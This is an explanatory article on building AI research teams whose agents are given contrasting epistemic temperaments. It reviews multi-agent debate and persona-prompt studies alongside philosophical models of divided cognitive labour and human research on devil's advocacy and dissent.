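# AI research teams with deliberately different epistemic temperaments

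## What an epistemic temperament is and why a team might mix them

An epistemic temperament is a consistent way of investigating. It includes how likely an investigator thinks a claim is at the outset, how much evidence they need to accept it, how far they stray from familiar ideas and how easily they change their mind. People, including scientists, differ in these traits, and some designers of AI systems now try to reproduce the differences. They assign several AI agents to one research question, instruct one to be a skeptic, another an enthusiast and a third a methodologist, and hope the mixed team will reach the truth more often than a team of identical agents would.

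### Agents, prompts and ensembles

A language model is a program that continues text. It produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, usually drawing each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. The same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called "temperature", which is unrelated to temperament, controls how random the choice is.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2025), the model writes a plan, acts on it by running code or searching the literature, takes in the result and plans again. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used such agents as statisticians. Each agent received a dataset and a hypothesis, for instance that soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned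 players. It chose its own variables and statistical model, and had an hour or 250 messages, whichever ran out first, to submit a report, its code and a verdict on the hypothesis.

The usual way to give an agent a temperament is a persona prompt, an instruction to act as a certain kind of person. Bertran and colleagues began with a neutral prompt describing an expert statistician with a doctorate. For a skeptical version, they added a paragraph in which the analyst suspects that the hypothesis is false and expects to disconfirm it "unless the data overwhelmingly compel you otherwise". In the paragraph added for an enthusiastic version, earlier research has convinced the analyst that the hypothesis is true, but the analyst must still be open about how strong the new evidence is. The data, tools and required report stayed the same.

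A mixed team has to beat a homogeneous ensemble, in which the designer combines the answers from several runs of one model with one prompt. The best-known method is self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The model answers the same question many times, reasoning in writing each time, and the designer takes the most common final answer. The runs differ only by chance, and the method assumes that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while faulty ones scatter. With forty samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

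Multi-agent debate adds communication. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out what became the standard procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. The program pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. The agents go through this exchange again for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds.
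4. The agents' last answers become one. In the original experiments the agents almost always converged by themselves, though sometimes on a wrong answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the last step as a majority vote.

On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67% right, a majority vote among several agents 69%, and debate 82%. Debate also took more computation, because every agent answers again in every round.

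All of these agents were copies of one model with one prompt. In a side experiment, Du and colleagues told the agents to behave like a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. This 3.1-point gain is smaller than the 4.6-point uncertainty they report for the first figure. The personas also differ in what they are supposed to know, which is separate from how they investigate.

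### The four parts of a temperament

*Starting belief*, which statisticians call a prior, is the probability an investigator gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The *acceptance threshold* is how probable the claim must become before the investigator accepts it. *Appetite for exploration* is the willingness to try untested ideas when refining a familiar one would be safer. *Readiness to revise* is how easily contrary evidence or opinion shifts a position the investigator already holds. For a language model, all four describe its output over many runs and imply nothing about an inner life.

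The parts of an epistemic temperament can vary separately. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models that hold different information, includes a prompt for an "assertive" character who forms hypotheses quickly, sometimes faster than the evidence warrants, but updates when other people's evidence is compelling. This character has a low threshold for accepting a hypothesis and a high readiness to revise it. Someone could have the opposite combination, taking years to accept a theory and then never giving it up. Starting belief can also vary independently of the other parts. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), the experimenters gave agents claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They varied the plausibility of the claim independently of the agent's disposition, which ranged from "credulous"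 (trusting) to "hardened" (skeptical and independent).

Even small changes in a prompt's wording can affect one part of an agent's temperament, such as how readily it gives way to others. Du and colleagues tried two ways of asking agents to update their answers. One prompt asked for an answer based on the other agents' opinions, and the other offered those opinions as additional advice. The second made agents slower to give way, and the debates ended in better answers.

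The closest idea in philosophy is Carolina Flores's "epistemic style". *Epistemic Styles* describes it as a way of interacting with evidence that expresses a unified set of settings, such as evidential thresholds and policies about whom to trust. Flores argues that no single setting can account for a style. For example, a gritty person needs a lot of evidence before she gives up the belief that she will succeed, which a high threshold explains, but she also tends to explain away bad news, discount the people who doubt her and look for signs of success. Flores also holds that people change styles with context, which makes style a better model than deep character for a temperament that a designer assigns with a paragraph of text. The fit is imperfect because Flores separates style from beliefs about the topic, while persona prompts tend to set both, so starting belief belongs on the list of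 settings for a temperament.

Several other things make agents differ, and it is easy to mistake them for temperament.

Liu and colleagues give each agent one profile for expertise and another for temperament. The expertise profile lists technical skills, such as survival analysis, and changes as the agent works. The temperament profile stays fixed and describes behavior on six scales, including one from refining old ideas to inventing new ones and another from critical scrutiny to constructive engagement. Two geneticists with the same knowledge can therefore be at opposite ends of all six scales.

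A task in a workflow also differs from a temperament. "Write the code" or "edit the draft" specifies what an agent must produce, and either a skeptic or an enthusiast could produce it. An instruction to reach a particular result is also a task. Bertran and colleagues had two further personas whose prompts told the agent to search for whatever analysis best supported the hypothesis. A person of any temperament can take on the job of arguing for one side.

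A team can also get variety by using different underlying models. Models from different companies were trained on different data in different ways, so they differ in knowledge and habits even when given the same prompt. Liu and colleagues mention this option but chose not to use it. Bertran and colleagues ran every persona on four models, which lets them separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model.

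The last is sampling randomness, which makes two runs of the same skeptic differ, sometimes by a lot. A temperament shifts the whole spread of results, so you can't detect it from one run of each persona.

### Why careful inquirers can disagree

Two investigators who see the same evidence and reason correctly may still reach different conclusions. William James gave a reason for this in "The Will to Believe" (1896). An inquirer has two different aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors could believe nothing, while someone who cared only about truth could believe everything they came across. Everyone else balances the two aims, and James thought the evidence could not dictate how. He was arguing against the philosopher W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, and he compared Clifford to a general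 who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

Richard Pettigrew turns the balance into a number in *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015). Let R be the value of believing something true and W the cost of believing something false, and let suspending judgment count as zero. If a claim has probability p, believing it has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W. When W is at least as large as R, belief beats suspension once p exceeds W/(R + W). An inquirer who weights the two equally has a threshold of 50%, and one who counts an error as nine times as bad as a truth is good has a threshold of 90%. (If R is larger than W, suspending never pays, and the inquirer always takes a side.)

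The same balance can affect starting beliefs. Pettigrew considers someone facing nine rival hypotheses with no evidence favoring any of them. A person who gives heavy weight to the best possible outcome may put most of their confidence in one hypothesis, while a person who guards against the worst outcome spreads it evenly over all nine.

Suppose a laboratory result is ten times more likely if a compound slows tumor growth than if it doesn't. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by ten. A starting belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, or 53%. The last column shows the belief after a second, independent result of the same strength.

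| Starting belief | After one result | After two results |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% |

With a threshold of 50%, the investigators who started at 10% and 30% accept the claim after one result, and the one who started at 2% accepts it after two. With a threshold of 90%, nobody accepts it after one result. The investigators who started at 10% and 30% accept it after two, and the one who started at 2% would need a third.

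Nobody in this example has made a mistake in reasoning, but philosophers dispute whether all three starting beliefs were reasonable. Defenders of "uniqueness" hold that a body of evidence permits only one rational response, while "permissivists" allow several. Pettigrew defends permissivism on Jamesian grounds in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022). If uniqueness is right, at most one member of a team with three different priors started with a rational one, and the designer's case for the team has to rest on what the members achieve together.

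The example takes the evidence as given, but a large part of research is deciding which experiment to run next. An investigator who is 81% confident in the claim might start building on it, while one who is 17% confident might run another control. Starting beliefs and thresholds change what investigators conclude from shared evidence, but temperament can also change which evidence they collect. Appetite for exploration matters mostly in this second way.

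### Skeptic, enthusiast and methodologist

The three characters that designers often reach for fit the four parts roughly as follows.

| | Skeptic | Enthusiast | Methodologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | Low | High | Near neutral |
| Acceptance threshold | High | Low | Depends on how sound the test was |
| Appetite for exploration | Low for new claims, higher for rival explanations | High | Moderate |
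| Readiness to revise | Drops a claim quickly, takes one up slowly | Takes a claim up quickly, drops it slowly | High when a flaw in the test comes to light |

Real prompts seldom specify every trait in the table. Bertran and colleagues' skeptical prompt sets a low starting belief and a high demand for evidence, but leaves exploration and revision to the model.

The methodologist falls somewhere between a temperament and a task, because it differs from the others mainly in what it checks. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes BLAZE, a research system with both a skeptic and a methodologist. The skeptic looks for hidden assumptions, confounding factors and exaggerated claims of novelty. The methodologist restates the idea as variables and alternative explanations, and when the existing evidence can't settle a disagreement,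 it helps design an experiment that could. A methodologist could have exactly the same prior and threshold as the skeptic and still catch different faults.

Other designers base their agents' temperaments on philosophy. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes CHAL, a debate system that offers twelve "epistemic personas" drawn from established philosophical traditions. The personas differ in what evidence they find compelling and where they place the burden of proof. Only the debaters have personas; the adjudicator follows separately chosen systems of logic and ethics, so that the standard of judgment stays fixed.

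### The case for a mixed team

James thought the most useful investigator has both an eager interest in one side of a question and an equally keen fear of being deceived. A mixed team divides these traits between an enthusiast, who has the interest, and a skeptic, who has the fear.

The tumor example shows what a designer might gain from mixing temperaments. Three investigators who all start at 30%, with a threshold of 50%, accept the claim together after the first result. A team that starts at 2%, 10% and 30% splits two to one. If the team accepts only what all its members accept, it returns to the laboratory for a second result. Identical agents would give this warning only by chance. Liu and colleagues make a related argument that agents who are too alike may settle too quickly on similar solutions when exploring, and philosophers of science have argued similarly about the division of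 labor among human scientists.

Spelled out, the case for mixing has five premises:

1. A prompt can change how an agent investigates, including which analyses it runs and what it accepts, and not just its tone.
2. Agents that investigate differently make different mistakes. In statistical terms, their errors have a low correlation.
3. The differences survive discussion, so that agents who read one another's work do not all drift to the same view regardless of whether it is right.
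4. Some decision rule, such as a vote, a veto or a judge, can turn the remaining disagreement into a better verdict.
5. The improvement is larger than what a uniform team would get from a matched budget, meaning the same number of answers or tokens.

A team whose agents never read one another's work can do without the premise about discussion. It still needs the other four.

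## Formal models of divided labour in science

Long before anyone could assign a temperament to an AI agent, philosophers of science were asking whether a research community does better when its members differ. They have mostly studied the question with small mathematical models and computer simulations. Imaginary scientists follow simple rules, and the modeler records how often, or how fast, the group finds what it is looking for. Four of these models come up often. The arguments for a mixed group differ from model to model, and some have survived criticism much better than others.

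### Two methods, one problem

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of perfectly rational chemists. They all work on the phlogiston theory of burning while the evidence favors it by 51 to 49, and they all abandon it at once when an experiment reverses the figures. Kitcher thought that anyone in charge of such a community would want some chemists to be slower to see the merits of the better-supported theory. He also gives real examples of stubborn scientists whose persistence he thought had benefited their fields. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than was probably reasonable, and Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible.

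In his model, a fixed number of workers choose between two methods of solving a problem. Each method has a *return function*, which gives the probability that it produces the answer when *n* people work on it. Extra workers raise this probability, but only up to a limit.

Suppose a team has six agents. If n of them work on a method, its probability of success is 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method A and 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method B. These probabilities have ceilings of 80% and 40%, and each added agent halves the remaining gap. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the team's chances of success are as follows.

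| Agents on A | Agents on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 78.8% | 0% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 77.5% | 20.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 75.0% | 30.0% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 70.0% | 35.0% | 80.5% |

The best split is four workers on A and two on B, even though A is twice as good as B at every staffing level. A sixth worker on A adds only about one percentage point to the team's chance of success, but would add 4.5 points as the only worker on B.

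Agents who each choose the method more likely to succeed never reach this split. An agent working alone has a 40% chance with A and a 20% chance with B, so it picks A. It still picks A if it knows that five colleagues are already working on it, because joining them would make it part of a group with a 78.8% chance, while its chance with B would still be 20%. Each agent correctly identifies the method more likely to succeed with its help, but the team's chance of success depends on how much that help adds.

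Kitcher found that selfish scientists can do better than high-minded ones. Suppose each successful method brings a prize, which is equally likely to go to anyone who worked on it. With all six agents on A, each has a 13% chance of a prize, and an agent who switches to B has a 20% chance. One agent switches, but a second would slightly lower its own chance by following, so the team settles at five on A and one on B, which is almost as good as the best split. But if a method needs a critical mass of workers before it produces anything, an agent who switches alone gains nothing, so everybody stays put. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors, who can move a whole group at once, might solve this problem.

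The designer of an AI team has even more control over who works on what than a laboratory director does, and can assign four agents to A and two to B. So Kitcher's argument supports dividing the work, but it doesn't require workers with different temperaments, since his prize-seekers all think alike.

The gain also depends on the two methods failing on different occasions. Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that they can't both succeed. That assumption can't hold with ceilings of 80% and 40%, so the example uses independence instead. If B succeeded only when A did, the four-two split would succeed 75% of the time and do worse than putting all six agents on A. The two allocations break even when A succeeds in 87.5% of the cases where B does, compared with 75% under independence. A moderate correlation between the methods is enough to eliminate the benefit.

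Kitcher also assumed that everyone can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. This is harder with rival theories, and for that case he compared the expected gains from committing to one theory and from waiting with the community divided. The two theories have probabilities *q₁* and *q₂*, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains *u₁* if it is true and loses *u₁* if it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount *u₂* when the true theory overcomes its current problems, which happens with probability *p* if enough people work on it. Dividing is better when *pu₂* > (*q₁* − *q₂*)*u₁*. If *u₂* is half of *u₁* and the theories are at 55% and 45%, dividing is better whenever *p* is above 20%. With the same *u₂* and the theories at 80% and 20%, dividing is never better. Kitcher's case for keeping a minority on the weaker theory is thus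 strongest when the two theories are about equally probable.

### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's model, scientists know each approach's odds of success before they choose one. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who don't know these odds and who differ in something very close to appetite for exploration. Designers of AI systems have since used the paper's idea of an epistemic landscape to generate research ideas.

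The simulation takes place on a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents one approach to a research topic, a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. Its height represents how important the resulting truths are. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but there are two hills. Scientists start at random places on the flat part and can see only the squares next to them. "Followers" prefer squares that someone else has visited and found valuable. "Mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has visited. "Controls" climb where they can and ignore everyone else.

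Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 steps on average. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to a population of 400 followers, the share of squares explored on the hills rose from 17% to 28%. They concluded that mavericks open up paths that help stuck followers move again, and that a mixed population is ideal in many fields.

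Weisberg and Muldoon's own figures don't quite support the second conclusion, since 400 mavericks with no followers explored 90%. Their case for mixing rested on an extra assumption that mavericks need more resources because they can't borrow techniques and equipment from their neighbors. That is plausible for human scientists, but they didn't build it into the simulation.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found a more serious problem in the program. Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited square if it is *more* valuable than the current one, but the code used "greater than or equal to". A follower that took one step across flat ground would therefore return to the equally good square it had just left, and go back and forth between the two forever. Another mistake made the controls stand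 still 98% of the time on flat ground.

Alexander and colleagues repaired the followers and counted each group's discoveries separately. When they added 50 mavericks to 100 followers, the share of the hills that the followers discovered fell from 23% to 21%. All of the improvement came from the mavericks' own exploring, and the stimulating effect on followers had disappeared. In groups of 100, the repaired controls took a median of 41 steps to find both peaks, while mavericks took 54. The fastest group, at 37 steps, was a uniform "swarm" in which every scientist steered away from whoever was nearest.

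Alexander and colleagues distinguish *epistemic coordination*, in which people work on different things, from *cognitive diversity*, in which people have different ways of choosing what to work on. A swarm has coordination without diversity, because all its members spread out by following the same rule. A designer who wants AI agents to explore more widely could likewise give them all one prompt that tells them to avoid what their colleagues have tried. A team with contrasting temperaments also has to outperform a team given that shared prompt.

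Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, rebuilt Weisberg and Muldoon's model and got a result that favored diversity. She objected that the followers in their model spend much of their time repeating other people's work, which earns nothing in the simulation and isn't what real followers do. The economist John Hicks, for example, built on Keynes's *General Theory* rather than repeating it. In her version, agents avoid repeating work when they can. "Explorers" choose the untried approach farthest from everything others have done nearby, and "extractors" choose the one closest to somebody else's best discovery.

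The outcome depended on how far the scientists could see and move. When they were limited to neighboring squares, groups made up only of explorers made the best start. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, while an even mix had found 8%. At ranges of three squares or more, mixed groups did best, and their advantage grew with the range, up to ten squares. Their results also varied less. At a range of ten, after 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for groups made up only of extractors and 3.1 for groups with 40% explorers. Thoma argues that this is because extractors can benefit from explorers only if they learn of the explorers' work and can reach it. When everyone could see the whole landscape, mixing still helped, but overall progress was slower, apparently because the extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher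 one.

In the mixed groups at a range of ten, extractors discovered more than four times as much per agent as explorers. Someone who scored the agents individually might therefore remove the explorers, which would make the team worse. The same could be true of AI agents with skeptical or enthusiastic personas, so testing each persona alone can't show whether it belongs on a team.

Both of these landscapes are smooth, so approaches close to a good one are also good. Alexander and colleagues also tried rugged landscapes, where a scientist's position is a list of up to 96 beliefs and the value of each belief can depend on many of the others. Letting scientists copy one another's improvements made no real difference to how well they did when the values were random, but it sped up the search when the values were correlated. The best way to search therefore depends on the shape of the problem,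 which researchers seldom know in advance.

### Keeping a theory alive for long enough

On these landscapes, a scientist who tries an approach learns its true value at once. Real experiments can give misleading results, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman built two models, in 2007 and 2010, that allow for this. His historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large and careful study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria, partly because its stain shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the theory, and few collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory decades later.

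The model is a *two-armed bandit*, which takes its name from a slot machine with two levers. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the 2007 version with doctors and drugs:

1. An old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and the doctors don't know which. (In fact it is better, at 50.1%.)
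2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she currently prefers.
3. She updates her belief by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
4. The doctors repeat this until they are all confident in the new drug or have all gone back to the old one.

Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If a run of bad luck pushes everyone's belief below 50%, they all stop prescribing it and never learn that they were wrong.

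Zollman compared groups of doctors in which everyone sees all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbors. The ring groups were slower but more often right, because a misleading batch of results reaches only a few people and the others keep testing. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect.

Stubbornness can have the same effect. In the 2010 version, a doctor's starting opinion about a drug works like results from imaginary past patients. Suppose two doctors both expect a drug to work half the time, but one's opinion is worth 4 imaginary patients and the other's is worth 4,000. By bad luck, the drug then helps only 470 of 1,000 real patients. The first doctor's estimate drops to 472/1,004, or 47.0%, and the second's to 2,470/5,000, or 49.4%. If both think the alternative works 48% of the time, the first doctor abandons the drug and the second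 keeps testing it.

When Zollman made everyone in the group very stubborn, the ranking reversed and groups that shared all their evidence did best. Stubborn doctors in a ring did badly because each saw too little evidence to overcome such a strong starting opinion, and many groups were still divided after 10,000 rounds. Stubbornness or limited communication alone protects a group from giving up on an option too early, but the two together can stop it from ever agreeing. Zollman concluded that groups benefit from *transient diversity*, disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then ends.

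Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far these results depend on the chosen numbers, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting, and found that the benefit of restricting communication was fragile. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it had vanished by 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, small samples and nearly equal options. They mention a similar result from an experiment on people, in which less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches.

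The need for transient diversity held up better, appearing in all the models they discuss. They think there are better ways to get it than hiding data. One is to have more stubborn or more exploratory researchers, who keep investigating both options even when one looks worse. Another is to demand more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. These methods involve three of the four parts of an epistemic temperament: readiness to revise, appetite for exploration and the acceptance threshold.

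Zollman's simulations provide good support for giving AI agents certain temperaments, but weaker support for giving them *different* ones. All the simulated doctors follow the same rules, and a whole group can be stubborn. Only their starting beliefs have to differ. If every doctor begins with 40% confidence in the new drug, nobody prescribes it and the group learns nothing. One enthusiast is enough to start producing evidence, and the skeptics can learn from that doctor's patients.

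### Diversity against ability

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made the best-known claim in this literature in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They argued that a team picked at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's best individuals, a result many people know by the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

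The agents in one version of the model work as a relay. *The Logic of Diversity*, an explanation of the result for general readers, describes them as taking turns, with each one starting where the last one stopped. An agent improves the current solution until it gets stuck, then hands it on, and the team finishes when nobody can improve it any further. The theorem has four main conditions:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse.
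- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, some agent in the pool can improve it.
- One type of agent has the highest average performance when working alone.

A small example meets all of these conditions. There are four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the team is equally likely to start from any of them. Agents of type P can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but are stuck at 3. Agents of type Q can get from 3 to 4 but are stuck at 1 and 2. Working alone, a P agent averages 3.75 points and a Q agent averages 2.75. If we draw many agents from a pool that is half P and half Q, the top performers are all P, and a team of them averages 3.75 however large it is, because they all get stuck at 3. A team with at least one agent of each type always reaches 4.

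A random pair contains both types only half the time and averages 3.63, so two of the best beat two chosen at random. A random team of three averages 3.81 and beats three of the best. More generally, the theorem shows that under its conditions there is some pool size and team size at which the random team does better, but it doesn't determine whether a particular team is large enough.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". Her main complaint is that the theorem's conclusion adds little to its assumptions. As the pool grows, the team of the "best" becomes copies of a single agent, which do no better together than that agent would alone. The random team eventually includes every type, and one of the theorem's conditions guarantees that somebody in it can always make progress. On this reading, the theorem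 shows that a team that can't get stuck beats a team of clones that can, which has little to do with how a real group of strong and varied experts would perform.

Hong and Page also ran simulations, in which the best performers weren't exact copies of one another. The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports that random groups of 10, 20 and 40 did better on average than equally large groups of top performers. Page, in *Making the Difference*, explains the gain in problem solving as "superadditivity": people who combine their tools can do things together that none of them could do alone. This benefit differs from Kitcher's, in which two groups work side by side and the community needs only one to succeed.

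One weakness of Hong and Page's simulations is that they give each possible solution a random value, so a solution's neighbors provide no clue to how good it is. An agent that does well on one such landscape has a search method that happens to suit those values, which is hard to call ability, and it may do no better than any other agent on the next landscape. Philosophers later smoothed the landscape so that similar solutions had similar values. They found that agents that did well on one landscape also tended to do well on others, and that groups of the best performers beat diverse groups. When the agents had a wider range of search methods available, diverse groups did better again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication of the original models, concludes more harshly that they can't provide reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability,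 although it sometimes may.

### What a mixed team would need

Huang argues in *Landscapes and Bandits* that the landscape and bandit models fit into a single framework, and the two models do place similar demands on anyone building a mixed team.

The members of a team with mixed temperaments have to search differently, meaning that they get stuck in different places. A skeptic and an enthusiast who run the same analysis and describe it in different tones count as the same type. Outperforming a uniform team is also harder than Hong and Page's theorem suggests, because runs of one language model with one prompt aren't clones in the theorem's sense. Random sampling already makes them vary, and contrasting temperaments have to add variety beyond that.

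The team also needs some way to recognize success. Kitcher's chemists can recognize a correct structure, the scientists on the landscapes can see the height of a square, and Hong and Page's agents never mistake a worse solution for a better one. This is realistic when a computer can check a proof or a test suite can check a program. It is much less realistic when analysts study whether referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, because they have no known answer to check against and each analyst's result depends on debatable choices. On questions like that, someone on a mixed team may well find the right answer while the team still reports a wrong one.

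Finally, the disagreement has to last until evidence resolves it. An AI skeptic that gives in after one confident message does not prevent premature consensus, and one whose prompt forbids it from ever being convinced will keep the team divided permanently. In Zollman's model, the doctors eventually agree because their disagreement keeps producing new results from patients. Agents that argue about a fixed set of facts without running more tests get no new evidence that could bring them to agree.

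## Dissent and cognitive diversity in human teams

The doctors in Zollman's model disagree because they believe different things, whereas an AI skeptic disagrees because it was prompted to. Among people, dissent is *authentic* when someone voices it because they believe it and *assigned* when their role requires it. Experiments suggest that the same words can affect a group differently depending on which kind of dissent its members think they are hearing.

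### The same argument from a devil's advocate

The devil's advocate is the familiar form of assigned dissent. The Catholic Church created the position in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and some business schools later taught the technique to managers. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had long doubted that a devil's advocate could replace a real dissenter, and she describes two experiments on the question in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

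In one experiment, groups of four considered how much compensation to award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. Partitions separated the members, who communicated by computer. Each participant favored a low award and read messages in which two of the others agreed with her. The experimenters had written all the messages in advance. The remaining member either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was giving her own opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. She made the same arguments in both cases.

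Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the messages or the case file, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the view they already held. The technique seemed to make them defend their position, although it is supposed to make people look for weaknesses in it.

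*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible. The devil's advocate's real view was either unknown to the group, known to oppose the case she was making, or known to agree with it. An authentic dissenter using the same script led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the devil's advocates did. It made no difference which devil's advocate a group had, although the one who openly believed her argument differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue it.

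Nemeth's explanation is that role-playing shows no courage or conviction, and that people think differently about an opponent they can't persuade. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she also says that a majority gets its power from unanimity, so even a mistaken challenge can free people from the majority's influence.

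In the 2001 experiment, the "authentic" dissenter and the devil's advocates were all accomplices typing from a script. The experiment therefore varied what the audience believed about the dissenter, not her sincerity. The equivalent variable in an AI team is whether the other agents know about the skeptic's persona prompt. A designer can easily hide the prompt, but we can't learn from experiments on people whether language models also discount a critic they know is playing a role.

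Neither task had a known right answer, so the experiments show that authentic dissent broadens thinking, but not whether it leads to truer conclusions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, raise this doubt about research on dissent in general, since a more creative solution isn't necessarily a better one.

### When a devil's advocate helps

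Older research is more favorable to assigned dissent. It also covers *dialectical inquiry*, in which the critic attacks the original plan and offers a rival one. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of such techniques since 1969. The experiments, mostly on students, favor devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly of practicing managers, support dialectical inquiry. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1990 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Charles Schwenk as evidence that both techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, report that both had outperformed "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches" in earlier research.

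Those results don't contradict Nemeth's, because a devil's advocate could be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. In the expert-based approach, managers base their decisions on analyses and proposals from their staff, and a devil's advocate gives them a criticism they would not otherwise have heard. Nemeth and colleagues instead compared a devil's advocate with an apparently sincere dissenter who made the same criticism.

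Some of the older experiments also had no live advocate. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants devised strategies for a company after receiving the expert, devil's advocate or dialectical version of the advice, in writing or on videotape. Written criticism can help through its content alone, and there is no colleague whose sincerity readers might doubt. Techniques like these also give a discussion more structure, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this could explain some of the benefit.

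Devil's advocates have helped groups on at least one task with a right answer. In *Devil's Advocates*, Roberto (2012) describes an experiment that he, Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon published as *Uncovering hidden profiles*. Groups tried to solve a murder mystery in which each member had a clue that the others lacked. In some groups, the experimenters asked one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. Those groups did much better than groups given the ordinary instructions.

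The experimenters didn't observe how the advocates behaved, but these advocates could ask questions, which can bring out clues, whereas those in Nemeth's experiments argued for a fixed position from a script. Roberto adds that, in his other research, devil's advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones. If the same is true of AI agents, a prompt that tells a skeptic to ask what the others have found may work better than one that tells it to object.

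### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists call the situation in the murder mystery a *hidden profile*. The group as a whole has enough information to find the best answer, but the facts each member starts with point to a worse one. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each student studied a sheet listing some of the candidates' good and bad points and had to return it before the discussion.

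| | Candidate C | Each of candidates A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| On one student's sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| On all three sheets combined | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

C is clearly the best candidate, but looks like the worst to anyone who has read only one sheet. All three students know C's three bad points, but six of C's seven good points appear on only one sheet each. For the other candidates, everyone knows the good points, and the bad points are scattered across the sheets.

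Groups are bad at hidden-profile problems. In the 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus that introduced them, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% of groups with a hidden profile. Members tend to bargain over their initial preferences, and when they discuss facts, they mostly repeat ones that everyone already knows or that support their own choice.

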